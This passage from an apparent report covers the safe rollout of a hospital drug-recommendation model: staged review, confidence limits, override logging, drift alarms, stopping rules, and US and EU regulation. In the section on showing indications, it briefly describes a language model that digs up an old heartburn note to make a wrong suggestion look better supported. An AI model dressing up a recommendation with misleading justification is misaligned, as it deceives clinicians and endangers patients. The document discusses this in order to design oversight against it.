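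The number of patients in each stage limits what reviewers can learn. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of serious errors is still about 3%. With still none after 500 patients, it is about 0.6%. These limits apply to all drugs combined, and reviewers will have less evidence about each one. If 2% of patients receive a particular drug, only about ten of the first 500 will have taken it, which is too few to judge its safety.

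An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions, handles this better. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. Despite these requirements, the pilot's safety is still disputed. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026, about three months after the pilot started, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending it.

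A hospital could adapt the stages by counting patients separately for each drug. At first, only a pharmacist would see the recommendations and decide which to pass on. Clinicians would then see them directly, while a pharmacist checked each accepted drug before the patient received it. After that stage, the hospital would check only a sample, with more cases from high-risk drugs and doubtful pairs. If 50 patients received a rarely recommended drug, a plain 10% sample would include only about five of them.

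### Showing indications and logging overrides

The system should show each suggestion with an indication from the patient's record, such as "bleeding stomach ulcer, endoscopy on Tuesday". A clinician can check this more easily than a score or a list of influential codes. If the system finds no indication, it should withhold the suggestion or prompt the clinician for the missing information.

Suppose the model recommends an acid suppressant because the patient is on heparin, and a language model then searches the record for a plausible indication. It may find an old note about heartburn and make the suggestion look better supported than it is. Results from Jacobs, Chanda and their colleagues suggest that this would make clinicians more likely to accept a mistake. A safer system would check for an indication separately, using criteria written by pharmacists, before showing the suggestion.

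It may also help to have clinicians enter their own plan before they see the model's advice, as the doctors in Festor's simulation did. This would also show which orders they changed after seeing the advice, which an ordinary log can't show. The extra step takes time, so a hospital could reserve it for high-risk drugs.

For every suggestion, the log should record the model version, the score, the indication displayed, the clinician's response, what the patient received and whether the order came from an order set. Clinicians need a quick way to give a reason for rejecting a suggestion, such as "no indication", "already treated" or "unsuitable for this patient". A cluster of "no indication" responses for patients on heparin would be direct evidence that the model had learned to suggest drugs because they are often prescribed with heparin.

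Clinicians may accept suggestions because they are good, because they are convenient or because nobody has time to check them, so a low rejection rate is not evidence of safety. Reviewers should sample accepted suggestions as well as rejected ones, and look for patients whose clinicians ordered an important drug that the model had left out.

### Drift alarms and stopping rules

A drift alarm compares current prescribing with the baseline from the silent trial. Suppose 60% of patients on heparin received an acid suppressant before launch. In a month with 200 such patients, the standard error is

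√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. An alarm set at three standard errors would sound above about 70%, so it could easily miss the rise to 70% in the earlier example. With 600 patients over three months, the standard error falls to 2 points and the alarm would sound above 66%. A hospital can use a monthly check to catch sudden changes and a quarterly one to catch smaller ones.

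An alarm may have a cause other than the model, such as an increase in admissions of patients at risk of bleeding or a new guideline recommending the drug. Comparing patients with and without visible suggestions helps separate the model's influence from these changes. Staff should also monitor the model's input data, because a new coding system or a missing laboratory feed can make the model unreliable before there is a noticeable change in prescribing.

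The hospital should write its stopping rules before launch, when there are no results yet for anyone to defend. The limits below are examples, and each hospital has to set its own based on the drug's risk.

| Finding | Example of a limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in a doubtful drug pair | More than three standard errors above the baseline | A pharmacist reviews recent cases and the comparison group |
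| Unnecessary or unsafe suggestions for one drug | Lower 95% limit above 5% | The hospital withdraws the drug from the list |
| Credible severe harm, or a near miss | One case | The hospital suspends the drug at once and investigates |
| Failure in the patient data | Allergies or kidney results missing or wrong | The hospital switches off the whole recommender |
| New model version | Any change in weights, data or drug list | The old version stays in use until the new one passes the audit |

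For example, if reviewers find 12 problems among 100 suggestions, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 7% to 20%. The lower limit is above 5%, so the hospital would withdraw the drug. Applying this rule every week makes a false alarm more likely. If the true rate were exactly 5% and each check had a 2.5% chance of wrongly triggering a withdrawal, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 73%. A temporary withdrawal is usually a reasonable precaution, but the hospital should use a larger sample before making it permanent.

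A named doctor or pharmacist needs the authority to switch the system off without waiting for the vendor, and the ordering screen has to work normally without it. After switching it off, the hospital should find patients already affected by recommendations that clinicians accepted, since a patient may go home with an unnecessary drug and keep taking it for months.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

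The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes clinical decision support software from US regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software can't analyse medical images or signals, it has to work with medical information, it has to support a health professional's decision, and the professional has to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently. The last condition is the most relevant to learned co-prescription patterns. If a model recommends a drug because another drug is on the record, but the display gives a different reason, the clinician can't review the actual basis.

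The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on how it interprets these conditions in January 2026, replacing the September 2022 version. The new version is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a paper on autonomous AI prescribing, cites a commentary that describes the revision as relaxing the rules. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a developer who departs from it should be ready to explain why. A disclaimer telling clinicians to use their own judgement doesn't settle whether software qualifies for the exclusion, and software that doesn't qualify may need FDA authorisation.

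A separate US federal rule, HTI-1, published in January 2024, requires developers that supply predictive decision support as part of a certified EHR system to give users information about it. Since January 2025, they have had to provide details that include the model's intended use, its training data, any external validation and the plans for updating it. A hospital could use this information to find out whether a model was trained on a single hospital's orders, but not whether it relies on a particular companion drug. The rule doesn't require the EHR developer to supply the same details for every model that a hospital builds or buys elsewhere.

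In December 2025 the government proposed removing these transparency requirements as part of a wider deregulation known as HTI-5. Buyers should check the proposal's current status before relying on the federal rule. Either way, they can require the same information in the purchase contract, along with results of the companion-drug tests.

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, covers software intended to inform treatment decisions for individual patients. Such software is usually in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a decision based on it could seriously worsen a patient's health, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A recommender for anticoagulants could therefore face much stricter requirements than one for vitamins. An outside body must assess products in these classes, and the manufacturer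 must keep monitoring their safety after sale. The European Commission proposed changes to the regulation in December 2025, so a developer should check the classification rules before applying.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds requirements for AI in medical devices that need this outside assessment. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must reduce the risk of a feedback loop in which biased output influences later input. Developers must also examine training data for bias, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it, taking into account their tendency to rely too much on its output. The Act requires this human oversight to be effective and in proportion to the risk, which is narrower than Vinas and colleagues' claim that it prevents AI in healthcare from operating autonomously.

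As of December 2026, these requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. The original Act set a starting date of August 2027, and the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it to August 2028. Developers can find the final date in the amended text. None of these US or EU rules specifically requires the companion-drug tests, so a hospital that wants the results has to ask for them or run the tests itself.
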